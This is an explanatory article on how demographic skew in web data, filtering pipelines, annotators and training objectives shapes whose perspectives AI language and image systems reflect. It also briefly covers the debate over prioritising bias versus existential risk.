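# Demographic skew in AI training data: whose perspectives AI systems reflect, and whether this matters more than existential risk

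## What it means for an AI system to reflect some people more than others

Engineers build most current artificial intelligence (AI) systems through machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself until it can reproduce the patterns in a large number of examples. People supply those examples by writing web pages, taking photographs, labeling images and comparing answers, and some groups do much more of this than others. *Demographic skew* is the difference between the groups who supply or appear in a dataset and the population that the finished system serves. It matters especially for language models, which are trained to predict text and can then answer questions and write, because users ask them about matters on which people disagree. Some critics hold that the resulting bias deserves more urgent attention than the possibility of advanced AI causing human extinction. Others reply that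 neither concern should displace the other.

### From the first web page to the answer

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether an ageing mother who can no longer manage alone should move in with the family or into a care home. No single answer is right for everyone, and customs differ between countries and generations. Several groups of people will have shaped the reply. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, lists internet users, the crowd workers who give feedback, and the developers who make the high-level decisions.

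First, only people who have put something online about caring for parents can influence what a model learns about it from the web. According to ITU (2026), the United Nations agency for digital technologies, 6.3 billion people use the internet and 2 billion do not. The share of people online is 93 per cent in high-income countries and 32 per cent in low-income ones; 82 per cent in cities and 63 per cent in rural areas; and 79 per cent among men and 74 per cent among women. These figures include everyone who could have written something online, not just those who did. The web includes text from a daughter who describes her dilemma on a forum but none from a grandmother in a village without a connection, though the question is about people like her.

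Developers then run the pages they have collected through quality filters, which are rules or classifiers that select which pages to keep. These filters may keep a newspaper's advice column and discard a rambling thread in a regional dialect. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text that remains. If most of the remaining pages treat a care home as the ordinary choice, the model will assign a higher probability to sentences that recommend one, even if nobody intended that.

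Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Annotators, whom developers pay to label data or judge answers, compare two replies to the mother's case and pick the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then use the scores to train the language model further. The model's replies will therefore depend on whether annotators put more value on an old person's independence or on a child's duty to a parent.

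Some developers also write down how a model should behave. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" for its model Claude. Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, though many other people and several Claude models contributed, according to the acknowledgements in Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution*. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the company uses the document at various stages of training and that Claude uses it to construct synthetic training data. The much shorter 2023 version drew on sources as different as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*. A sentence in such a document about respecting a user's own wishes could affect the advice about the mother as much as a great many web pages, though very few people would have written it.

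Finally there is use. The language of the question matters, and so does anything the user mentions about age, faith or country.

A model's leanings can come from post-training as well as from the web text used in pretraining. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) tested this for one kind of leaning, the favouring of one country over another, by giving invented disputes to seven pairs of models, each with a base version (pretraining only) and a chat version (with post-training). In one dispute, a military aircraft strays into another country's airspace, the other country shoots it down, and the model must choose which side acted more justifiably. Six of the seven base models were close to neutral, but most of the chat versions were not. In six of the seven pairs, post-training moved the answers in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country or region.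 The largest shift was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, which went from no significant preference to odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. The French model Mistral favoured France only when prompted in French.

The models were small, and with seven families, a simple count of how many shifted in each direction could reflect chance. A more sensitive test, which also weighs the size of each shift, just reaches significance. Bladon and Bent also concede that base models may have leanings that a forced choice doesn't reveal. Still, the result makes it hard to infer a chatbot's leanings from only the web text it was trained on.

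### Three faults that share the name "bias"

*Social bias* is a pattern in a system's behaviour that disadvantages or misrepresents a group of people. The term covers at least three different faults.

An AI system may work less well for some people than for others. About 45 per cent of the images in ImageNet, a widely used collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1 per cent from China and 2.1 per cent from India, according to *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019). A classifier trained on ImageNet was worse at recognising a "bridegroom" in photographs from countries such as Pakistan and India than in those from North America and Western Europe.

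A system may instead link a group with certain traits. For example, some online translation tools assign a gender to a profession, as the Goethe-Institut mentions in its introduction to Crawford's *Ethics at arm's length*. A system may also present one group's opinions as its own. In 2023, Stanford HAI reported, based on a set of survey questions called OpinionQA, that language models at the time poorly reflected the views of Americans over 65, widowed people and people who regularly attend religious services.

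These faults can occur separately. The image classifier has no opinions that could be one-sided. A translation tool could be equally accurate for women and men who use it, yet turn a sentence about a doctor of unstated sex into one about a man. A chatbot might interpret a 70-year-old widow's messages correctly and not stereotype widows, yet answer every contested question as a young graduate would. Fixing one fault also doesn't fix the others, since a model whose opinions exactly matched those of a whole country would reproduce that country's prejudices too.

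### Missing people and misdescribed people

Suresh and Guttag use a hypothetical example to show why the origin of a fault matters. An engineer finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women until she has as many of women as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague's program, which was trained on people's ratings of earlier job candidates to predict who is suitable, seldom selects women. He also collects more examples of women, but this makes no difference.

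The smile detector's data lacked women, while the problem with the hiring data was unfair judgements of women, which more of the same judgements could not fix. Balancing a dataset changes a group's share of it but not the rate at which raters call the group's members suitable. If raters approve 60 per cent of men and only 40 per cent of equally qualified women, a program trained on their ratings of 100 women will learn, roughly, that women are suitable 40 per cent of the time. Training it on 900 women assessed by the same raters will teach it the same thing with more confidence.

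Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, make a related distinction between *statistical bias* and *societal bias*. They define statistical bias as a systematic mismatch between the data and the world as it is, which can come from unrepresentative sampling or faulty measurement. Bank loan records, for example, understate how reliably immigrants repay if many of them borrow informally. Societal bias is an injustice in the world that even accurate data will reflect. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) gives the example of redlining, racial discrimination in housing policy, whose effects would appear even in a perfect record of where people live. The two biases can overlap, as when police arrest one group more readily and a dataset then uses arrests as a measure of crime.

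The societal kind is older than computers. In the 1880s American life insurers charged Black customers the standard rate for two-thirds of the standard benefit, and defended this with census figures on mortality. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, recount how activists replied that death rates from the era of slavery need not hold for the future. The activists also argued that equal treatment was a matter of right whatever the figures showed, a point that a larger sample could not have settled.

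Language models often have trouble reflecting a group because text that names the group may well come from people outside it. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested four models from 2023 by having them answer questions as members of various groups. It compared their answers with what members wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer focused on not being able to see the crowds at the border, which is what a sighted person might imagine a blind person would say. On questions about what life with impaired vision is like, the models' answers were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own writing in 18 of 24 comparisons. Doubling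 the number of pages that mention blindness would do little to fix this if sighted people wrote the extra pages.

Even when the problem is that a group is underrepresented in the data, matching its share of the population may not be enough. Suresh and Guttag point out that a group making up 5 per cent of the population will make up about 5 per cent of a perfect random sample, which can be too few examples for a model to learn from. Developers may then need to collect more than the group's share so that the model serves the group better, even though this makes the dataset less representative of the population.

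### Representative of whom?

So "representative" can mean proportionate, or it can mean adequate for everyone. Chasalow and Levy conclude that the word "can rarely stand alone", so anyone using it needs to say which population they mean. For the question about the ageing mother, there are at least four options. A model could match the people who wrote its training text, which would leave out the 2 billion people who are offline. It could match its current users, a group that changes over time. It could match the adults of one nation, which is what Stanford HAI's comparison with American survey answers measures. Or it could match the world's population, in which case a Norwegian would receive an answer weighted towards the customs of India and China.

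The choice is more than a technical detail, and people sometimes make it without noticing. In 1929 the researchers Helen and Robert Lynd published *Middletown*, a study of a small Indiana city they had picked to be "as representative as possible of contemporary American life". They left the city's Black residents out of their results, but newspapers treated the book as a portrait of the country.

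A good match at one level can also conceal a bad one underneath. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, show this with a hypothetical case of two equally large groups. Applied to the mother, it runs as follows:

| Share who prefer the family home | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Model, when answering for each group | 20% | 80% | 50% |

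The model's figures match the whole population exactly but are reversed for each group. Checking only the last column would reveal no error.

Matching the population's views is not always desirable, most clearly on questions of fact. If one adult in ten believed that antibiotics cure colds, a model that reproduced the distribution of beliefs would tell one user in ten that they do. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a paper on designing AI for people whose values differ, therefore separates *correct* answers from merely *reasonable* ones. A correct answer is one that somebody can conclusively verify, or that the overwhelming majority of people across backgrounds would agree with. A reasonable answer has suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind it, or the agreement of "significant swaths of the population". These definitions help, but they depend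 partly on how many people agree, which can make a popular error or hatred look reasonable. The paper allows for further restrictions, such as safety rules, and acknowledges that a model that copies the frequency of opinions will also copy harmful ones, but somebody still has to decide which opinions are harmful.

Some cases involve both facts and values. In 2018 women led 5 per cent of the 500 largest American companies. Suresh and Guttag ask whether an image search for "CEO" should show that proportion, and note that Google had changed its results to show more women. Knowing the accurate figure is not enough to decide what the search should show, because the results may also affect whom people picture in the job.

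### Existential risk, AI ethics and AI safety

An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Two research communities study the dangers of AI. *AI ethics* focuses on present harms, such as discrimination. *AI safety* focuses on advanced systems that might pursue goals their makers did not intend, or that people might misuse on a catastrophic scale.

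The names "AI safety" and "AI ethics" are both contested. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, which would include work on bias, but they find that many researchers reserve the term for catastrophes caused by future systems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023), an essay on the quarrel between the two communities, objects that this narrow usage implies that discrimination isn't a safety issue for the people it affects. The label "ethics" is misleading too, since some of the most prominent moral philosophers working on AI focus mainly on the long-term future.

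In the dispute over which problem should take priority, one side holds that biased systems already injure people, that the extinction scenarios are speculative, and that talk of them draws money and regulators' attention away from present harms. The scholar Kate Crawford was an early voice for this side in a 2016 article. The other side holds that uncontrollable AI is a real possibility, and that working only on present harms while ignoring it would be futile. A third group says no one has to choose, because the same commercial pressures and weak accountability contribute to both problems. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* traces much of the disagreement to one estimate, how likely people are to build autonomous systems they cannot control.

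## Who is in the training data and whom the filters remove

Developers often begin a pretraining collection with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that goes back to 2008. The archive stores each page's address and text but seldom anything reliable about its author. Researchers who want to know whose text it contains therefore work from clues that often conflict, such as the ending of an address, the location of a server, a place name in a caption, or a site owner's "about me" page.

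### Where web pages come from

Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues (2026), in *FineWeb-CLaR*, tried to assign a region to each of the 30.9 billion documents in FineWeb (English) and FineWeb-2 (other languages), two open collections of filtered web text. Their program reads only the page's address. It tries several clues in a fixed order and stops at the first that works:

1. An explicit setting in the address, such as "country=ca".
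2. A lookup table of 1.3 million sites and parts of sites, which the researchers compiled from Common Crawl's records. The table can place a whole newspaper site in France, or only the "/uk" section of a multinational's site in Britain.
3. Other hints, such as "uk" in front of a company's name.
4. A national ending such as .de or .jp. The program skips endings like .ai and .tv, which sites all over the world use.

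This procedure placed 25.6 per cent of the documents. English pages are the main obstacle because so many have generic addresses ending in .com. In an earlier version of the dataset, which included only a small sample of the English pages, the procedure placed 57 per cent of the documents. The full version added roughly 26 billion English documents, and subtracting one version from the other shows that the procedure could place only about 19 per cent of them.

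Even when a page has a country label, the label means only that something in its address points to that country. The largest group is English pages labelled as British, with 1.33 billion documents. Britain probably ranks first because its sites often use .uk, while American sites, which likely produce more English text, use .com and stay unlabelled. Al Ghussin and colleagues also compared samples of their labels with the location of the server and with the region that the page declares in its code. Among their most confident labels, 22 per cent matched the server's country and 41 per cent matched the declared region. They give the example of Egyptian recipes in Arabic on a French server with a .com address, which have no single correct country.

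Some regions have more than a hundred times as many documents as others. The exact ratio is unreliable because three-quarters of the documents have no label, and the unlabelled ones are not a random sample. But labelling errors would have to be extreme to create a gap that large, and population doesn't explain it either. Oceania has about 719 million English documents. Middle Africa, which stretches from Chad to Angola and has more than four times as many people, has about 20 million, plus 1.6 million in its countries' own main languages.

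The gap is much weaker evidence of who wrote the documents. In a third of the language-and-region groups that the researchers studied in detail, more than half the documents come from a single website. In 83 groups, all of them come from one site, typically a multilingual portal or a content farm full of machine translation. A model may therefore learn about a place from text that nobody there wrote, and the document count would not show this.

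An older audit, *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021), used server locations to examine C4, a collection of English pages from April 2019 on which Google trained its T5 model. Of the addresses sampled, 51.3 per cent led to servers in the United States. India had 3.4 per cent as many pages as the United States, the Philippines 0.1 per cent and Nigeria 0.03 per cent, although all three have tens of millions of English speakers. Many sites rent space in foreign data centres, so these figures probably overstate the American share.

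### Image captions and language datasets

Captions often name the place in the picture, so they can show which countries a collection depicts. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) studied English captions for pictures of 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, in three large collections that developers use to train image models. They used a language model to find the place names in each caption, look them up in a geographical database and assign a country. A separate classifier checked that the picture showed the thing being studied. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada together accounted for 48.0 per cent of the samples, all of Africa for 3.8 per cent and South America for 1.8 per cent.

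Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Whose Data, Whose Benchmark?*, used a simpler method, matching captions in five collections against a list of countries, nationalities, capitals and some other cities. The United States came first in four collections, but with only 14 to 21 per cent of the captions they could place. Part of the difference may be that Americans tend to write "a house in Ohio" without naming the country, and the list can miss such captions. In the fifth, Iceland came first with 10.2 per cent. Captions record what a picture shows rather than who took it, and Iceland's share can hardly reflect population, since the country has only about 400,000 inhabitants.

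Both audits found that a country's visibility closely follows the size of its economy, with correlations of about 0.8. Population was a weaker predictor in Nayeem and Rafiei's data. Adding languages reduces the skew somewhat. Basu and colleagues found that South America's share was 1.8 per cent in English captions and 26.4 per cent in Spanish ones. In Nayeem and Rafiei's comparison of Wikipedia captions, the American share was 20.0 per cent in English and 8.5 per cent in French, German, Spanish and Japanese, but the ten largest economies still had more than half of the total.

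Researchers also build smaller datasets for particular tasks, such as translating or answering questions, and use them to train and test language systems. In *AtlasNLP*, Nwatu, Amare and colleagues (2026) extracted 13,462 records of such datasets from the main archive of computational linguistics papers. Only 18.2 per cent of the records had clear evidence of which country's people or texts the dataset represents. Among those records, the United States, China, India, the United Kingdom and Germany accounted for 36.4 per cent of the links between datasets and countries, while 39 of 197 countries had none. Datasets for those 39 countries may still exist, but no paper in the archive documents one.

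Nwatu and colleagues also compared the country each dataset represents with the country where its makers work. In 39 of the 62 countries with enough records, foreign institutions had made most of the datasets. Only 22 per cent of the datasets for Nigeria involved a Nigerian institution, and 11 per cent of those for Egypt involved an Egyptian one. Outside researchers may do this work well, and some may be emigrants, but they decide what to ask about a country, and a count of datasets per country would not show that.

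### Reddit, Wikipedia and the choice of sources

None of these audits covers age or sex. For those, writers still often cite figures from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argued that a larger dataset is not automatically more diverse. The paper argued that people drop out at every step, with some lacking internet access, some leaving sites where others harass them, and some writing where crawlers seldom look. Older people's blogs about age discrimination are hard for crawlers to find, for example, because few other sites link to them.

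Developers favoured Reddit and Wikipedia as sources. A 2016 Pew Research Center survey found that 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men and 64 per cent were between 18 and 29. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15 per cent were women or girls. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) gives somewhat different Reddit figures for 2016, 71 per cent men and 59 per cent aged 18 to 29, and adds that 43 per cent called themselves liberal and 19 per cent conservative. The Reddit figures cover only one country. They are relevant to the period in which OpenAI built GPT-2 and GPT-3 but are poor evidence about Reddit in 2026.

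The young men on Reddit helped choose GPT-2's training text, but other people wrote most of it. OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. In an open copy of that collection, Gururangan and colleagues found that the most common sites were British and American news outlets such as the BBC and the *Guardian*, and that 1 per cent of sites supplied 75 per cent of the documents. Journalists are also unrepresentative. In 2018, racial minorities made up 37 per cent of the American population but 17 per cent of newsroom staff. On Wikipedia, by contrast, the surveyed contributors write the articles themselves, so the imbalance among them directly affects who writes the text.

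### Language identification

Developers filter the raw pages, and an early step is to sort them by language. A classifier estimates how likely each page is to be in English, and developers discard pages that score below a cutoff.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, tested whom this step and several quality filters remove. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the owner, and used automated methods to extract the owner's interests, occupation and location. They took another page at random from each site and ran four language identifiers and six quality filters on it. To compare most of the filters, they checked whose pages would disappear if developers discarded roughly the lowest-scoring tenth.

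All the pages had already passed a basic check for English, but one of the language identifiers, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Lucy and colleagues found two reasons. The identifiers sometimes fail to recognize English that contains foreign names of people, places and products. Other pages are in two languages, like a shop's site that describes each product in English and Chinese, and the software tends to treat each page as having one language. All four identifiers gave Asian sites the lowest scores even after the researchers allowed for topic and length. The true effect may be larger, since the study excluded English pages that failed the basic check.

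### Word blocklists

A blocklist is a cruder tool that removes a whole page if it contains any word on the list. C4's list has about 400 words. Most relate to sex, and a handful are racial slurs or white supremacist terms.

Dodge and colleagues published C4 with and without this step, so its effect is easy to measure. The list cut the number of documents by about 8 per cent, from 395 million to 365 million, and the amount of text by 21 per cent, from 198 billion to 156 billion tokens (roughly, words). The discarded pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average of 430 for the surviving pages. This would be expected of a rule that rejects a page for a single word, because a longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. A long forum thread about washing and dressing an elderly parent could disappear because of one anatomical term.

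Dodge and colleagues found that the list also disproportionately removed pages in African American English and pages that discuss LGBTQ+ identities. Bender, Gebru and colleagues grant that such a list probably catches pornography and some hate speech. But it includes words like "twink", which gay men use among themselves, and it blocks slurs even when their targets have reclaimed them. The training data may then contain less of what a group writes about itself, while keeping much of what others write about the group in politer words.

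### Classifiers that recognise "good" text

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper on GPT-3, describes how OpenAI ranked web pages by quality. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish texts they trusted (Wikipedia, a collection of books and pages linked from Reddit) from unfiltered Common Crawl. The classifier then scored each page in the crawl from 0 to 1 by how closely it resembled the trusted texts. Reddit users' votes therefore influenced which pages were kept, even among pages that no Reddit user had seen.

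OpenAI wanted mostly high-scoring pages but also some unusual ones, so its filter chose pages partly at random. For each page, the program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small numbers are common and large ones rare, and keeps the page if the number is greater than one minus the page's score. OpenAI set the distribution's parameter to 9 and used software in which the numbers start at zero, so the chance of drawing a number greater than x is 1/(1 + x)⁹. Replacing x with one minus the score gives a page's chance of being kept, 1/(2 − score)⁹.

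| Score | The draw must exceed | Pages kept out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 4,241 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 943 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 260 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 31 |

A page with a score of 0.9 is kept about 42 per cent of the time and one with a score of 0.1 about 0.3 per cent of the time, so the higher-scoring page is more than 130 times as likely to be included. The rule is also strict overall. *The Pile* (2021), an open training collection, tested it on part of Common Crawl with a different classifier. OpenAI's setting would have kept 6 per cent of the pages, and *The Pile* used a milder one that kept 24 per cent.

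To find out which writers such a classifier favours, Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from OpenAI's description and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Each newspaper had a known location, which the researchers could match with census data. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated places scored higher, but the effect of each characteristic was small. An increase of one percentage point in the average score went with 14 more percentage points of urban population, 17 more points of adults with degrees, or a doubling of house prices. Together, the characteristics of schools and places explained only about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had a larger effect. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered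 the score by 5 points, which would also count against a forum post in which a daughter writes about her mother.

Small effects can add up, however, and the Pareto rule enlarges them. By the study's estimates, articles from a school in a wholly urban county where 60 per cent of adults have degrees would score about 11 points higher on average than those from a school in a wholly rural county where 20 per cent do and houses cost a quarter as much. If an article from the rural school scored 0.20 and one from the urban school 0.31, their chances of passing the filter would be 0.50 and 0.89 per cent, making the urban article almost 1.8 times as likely to enter the training data.

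Gururangan and colleagues found little sign that the scores track quality in any ordinary sense. Articles from factually unreliable news sites scored about as well as those from reliable ones. For essays by English learners, the essay question predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiners' marks did. Pulitzer-winning plays and poetry scored lower than amateur fan fiction. The classifier measures how closely a text resembles its trusted texts, as its design would suggest.

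Lucy and colleagues found that filter scores also depended on subject matter across the wider web. Discarding the tenth of pages that a GPT-3-style filter scored lowest would remove 33 per cent of pages from home inspectors' sites and 24 per cent from estate agents' sites. Keeping only its top-scoring tenth would retain 38 per cent of news correspondents' pages. A filter that used pages cited by Wikipedia as its model of good text removed a quarter of quilters' pages. Sites of people in less prestigious occupations tended to score lower, though the relationship was weak.

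Some results don't fit the idea that filters favour the powerful. Nearly all the filters favoured individuals' pages over organisations', partly because many company pages are short or repetitive product lists. The researchers also found no significant link between a country's economic output and its scores. For the quality classifiers, a site's topic generally mattered more than its region. People therefore lose out mainly because of what they write about, which still affects groups differently when their occupations and interests differ. The researchers did not try to infer gender or race, so the study does not show whether the filters treat men and women, or racial groups, differently.

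### What recent pipelines do

Developers of open datasets still use many of these filtering methods. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), a collection of European Portuguese with 41 billion tokens, combines the rules of FineWeb with those of Gopher, a language model from 2021. Gopher's rules, which need no trusted texts, reject pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, or that lack common function words. Although these rules look neutral, they removed 47 per cent of English pages from sites about women's fashion and 19 per cent from sites about law when Lucy and colleagues applied them. The fashion pages often consisted of product names and had probably relied on pictures.

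Where a language has little text online, developers have fewer examples from which to define quality. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026) describes a filter based on 2,221 articles from the Somali Wikipedia. The filter breaks each web page into overlapping sequences of five characters, calculates what share of them also appear in those articles, and removes the 15 per cent of pages with the lowest share. The developers chose this method because nobody had labelled any Somali text for quality. It needs few resources and selects for something like fluent Somali, but the writers of those articles set the standard for almost a million documents. A page in a regional variety with different spellings would presumably share fewer sequences with the articles, so it would be more likely to be removed.

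### Whether better models justify the filters

The main defence of filtering is that it produces better models. Much of the raw web is menus, privacy notices, spam and pornography, and nobody proposes to train on all of it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* reports that favouring high-scoring pages made the model better at predicting several other kinds of text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared ways of selecting training text and found that simple classifiers gave the best results of the quality filters it tested. Choosing sites by PageRank, which scores a site by the number of links to it and the importance of the linking sites, did worse than choosing pages at random. So the classifiers do more than favour popular websites, and a developer who stopped using them would probably get a worse model by the usual measures.

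However, filtering out too much text could make models worse at later tasks, according to Lucy and colleagues' summary of *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021). In that paper, Gao trained models on sets of web text filtered with the GPT-3 method at varying levels of strictness. Each set held 40 gigabytes, so a shortage of text cannot explain the worse results.

Some of the evidence for filters is also partly circular. In *Fine PT-PT Web*, four language models predicted the pages removed by the Gopher and FineWeb quality rules less well than the pages that stayed, and the developers took this as confirmation that the removed text was bad. But a model predicts text poorly when it was trained on little like it, whether the text is gibberish or an unfamiliar dialect. The pipeline also removed repetitive pages, which were easy to predict, so predictability is not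 the same as quality.

A similar problem affects the tests that developers use to decide whether a model has improved. Nayeem and Rafiei looked at spelling, dates, times and units of measurement in 11 common text benchmarks. In each benchmark, between 62 and 94 per cent of the forms they could classify were American. When they rewrote correct answers to one reading test with equally valid spellings, dates or times, the share that the official exact-match scoring accepted fell from 100 to 33 per cent, although the sample was small. A filter that removes other varieties of English might therefore lower a model's scores on such tests only slightly, or even raise them. To learn whether filtering also benefits the people whose pages it removes, developers would have to test the model on those people's language and questions.

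### What outsiders cannot check

Nearly all this evidence comes from open collections or from reconstructions. OpenAI did not publish GPT-3's training data, so Gururangan and colleagues had to rebuild its filter. Lucy and colleagues found that companies often describe their methods too vaguely for anyone to copy them. Leading developers still do not publish the data behind their models, so outsiders do not know which sources a company adds to text from the public web, how strict its filters are, or how many times it repeats the sources it prefers. Outsiders can show that a certain kind of filter favours foreign correspondents over home inspectors, but not how many pages by home inspectors, or by anyone in Chad, went into today's chatbots.

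## How learning turns uneven data into uneven behaviour

Training adjusts a model to minimise its average *loss*, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, over the training examples. Each example normally counts equally, so a group that supplies more examples has more influence on the model. Skewed data can therefore skew the model's behaviour even if every page and label is accurate and no developer prefers one group to another.

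### Why a low average error favours the larger group

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, write the average loss over a population as a sum over its groups. With two groups, it is:

total loss = (share of group A × loss on group A) + (share of group B × loss on group B)

The same arithmetic applies to a training set, where each group's weight is its share of the data. If group A supplies 2 per cent of the examples and group B supplies the rest, reducing group A's loss by 10 points lowers the total loss by 0.2 points. Reducing group B's loss by just over 0.2 points lowers the total by the same amount.

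Suppose the right answer is 0 for 90 per cent of the examples and 1 for the other 10 per cent, and nothing in the input shows which kind an example is. The model has to give the same prediction, p, for all of them. If the loss is the squared error, the average is 0.9p² + 0.1(1 − p)², which is lowest when p = 0.1. The error is then 0.01 for the majority and 0.81 for the minority, 81 times as much. Predicting 0.5 would give both groups the same error, 0.25, but training that minimises the average would not produce this prediction, because it raises the average from 0.09 to 0.25.

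The type of loss matters too. With absolute error, which doesn't square the distance, the best prediction is 0, so the minority has no effect on the prediction.

This conflict disappears if the input shows which group an example belongs to, because the model can then predict 0 for one group and 1 for the other. Real inputs often contain partial clues, such as a dialect, a place name or a mention of grandchildren. But a clue helps only if the model has seen it in enough examples to learn what it predicts.

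### From learned probabilities to answers

Language models minimise a different loss, based on the logarithm of the probability they gave the word that came next. In the 90/10 case, this loss is also lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If nine in ten passages about an ageing mother recommend a care home and one in ten recommends the family home, a well-trained model will give the family home a probability of 10 per cent.

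The minority answer can still disappear when the model writes its reply. A program chooses words from the model's probabilities, and one common method always picks the most likely word, so every user who asks about the mother gets the care-home answer.

Developers can instead let the program choose at random, with a setting called *temperature* that controls how strongly it favours likely options. The program raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5 the power is 2, so 0.9 becomes 0.81 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. After rescaling, the majority answer's share rises from 90 per cent to 0.81/0.82, or 98.8 per cent.

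| Temperature | Odds of the majority answer | Majority answer | Minority answers per million replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 250,000 |
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 90% | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 81 to 1 | 98.8% | about 12,000 |
| Always the likeliest | no minority answers | 100% | 0 |

A real chatbot picks one word or part of a word at a time, so the exact figures depend on how each answer is phrased. Post-training will also have changed the probabilities. But any temperature below 1 still shifts the output towards the more probable choices, so a model can match its training data closely and still give replies much more one-sided than the data.

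### How a group's error falls as data grows

In the 90/10 example, more data of the same kind would change nothing, since the best prediction would still be 0.1. In other cases a model does badly on a group because it has seen too few of its members. Rolf and colleagues propose a formula for how the error then falls:

error for group g ≈ σ²/(n_g)^p + τ²/n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group and n is the number from everyone. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own data can reduce. Data from anyone reduces the second, because some of what a model learns, such as how to find the edges of an object, is useful for everybody. The last term, δ, is error that no amount of data removes. The exponents p and q set how fast the returns diminish.

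If only the first term matters, with σ² = 1 and p = 0.5, two groups with 10,000 and 90,000 examples have errors of 1 per cent and 0.33 per cent. If the developer collects 100 times as much data in the same proportions, the errors fall to 0.1 and 0.033 per cent. The difference between the groups shrinks to a tenth of what it was, but the smaller group's error is still three times the larger group's.

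Adding data can also be a slow remedy. Halving the first term takes four times as many examples when p is 0.5 and 32 times as many when p is 0.2.

Rolf and colleagues fitted a version of the formula to five datasets. One contained photographs of skin lesions, which a model had to classify as benign or malignant. For patients aged 55 and over, the estimated p was 0.2 and examples from younger patients seemed to make little difference. Younger patients did benefit from the older patients' data. A large dataset can therefore help one group much more than another, even when both are in it.

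The formula also implies that a small group should supply more than its population share of the data, even if the developer cares only about the average error. If the dataset's total size is fixed and the groups differ only in size, the best share for each group is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). A group that makes up 10 per cent of the population should then supply about 19 per cent of the data if p is 0.5, and 25 per cent if p is 1. Because returns diminish as a group's data grows, an extra example from the small group would reduce the average error more than one from the large group if the data were sampled proportionally, despite the small group's lower weight in the average.

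This result assumes the same exponent for every group, which was often untrue of the real datasets. The estimates were also unstable: when the researchers used small pilot samples of book reviews to work out the best mix for a larger collection, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent over ten trials. The formula is more useful for explaining a trend than for deciding how many examples to buy.

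A more reliable finding came from experiments that kept the training set the same size and varied only the mix of groups. Over a wide middle range of mixes, the average error hardly changed, but the error for individual groups could change considerably. A developer who checks only the average may therefore not notice that the model does badly on one group, or that a different mix would help that group with almost no increase in average error. Training methods that give small groups extra weight helped most when a group had very little data, but they helped less than a better mix did.

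### When more data helps and when it does not

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, offer a way to diagnose such gaps. They split each group's expected error into three parts and the gap between two groups into the differences between those parts:

gap = |(noise₁ − noise₂) + (bias₁ − bias₂) + (variance₁ − variance₂)|

*Variance* is error that comes from which examples happen to be in the sample. If a developer trained the same kind of model on many different samples, its predictions for a person would vary, usually more for people from a group with few examples. *Bias*, in the narrow technical sense used here, is how far the typical prediction across all those samples is from the best possible one. It arises when a model is too simple, as when a straight line fits one group's pattern well but misses the curve in another's. *Noise* is the error that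 even the best possible prediction would make, because the input lacks some relevant fact.

More examples reduce variance, a more flexible model reduces bias, and only new kinds of information about people reduce noise. The split doesn't cover unfair labels (such as the job ratings in Suresh and Guttag's hiring example), which Chen and colleagues explicitly leave aside.

Their test on American census data shows how the parts can combine. A model had to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, without being told the person's sex. It wrongly classed 44.8 per cent of high-earning women as low earners, compared with 38.8 per cent of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people reduced the gap between the two error rates by 40 per cent. But the researchers estimated from this trend that a gap of about 4 percentage points would remain even with unlimited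 data.

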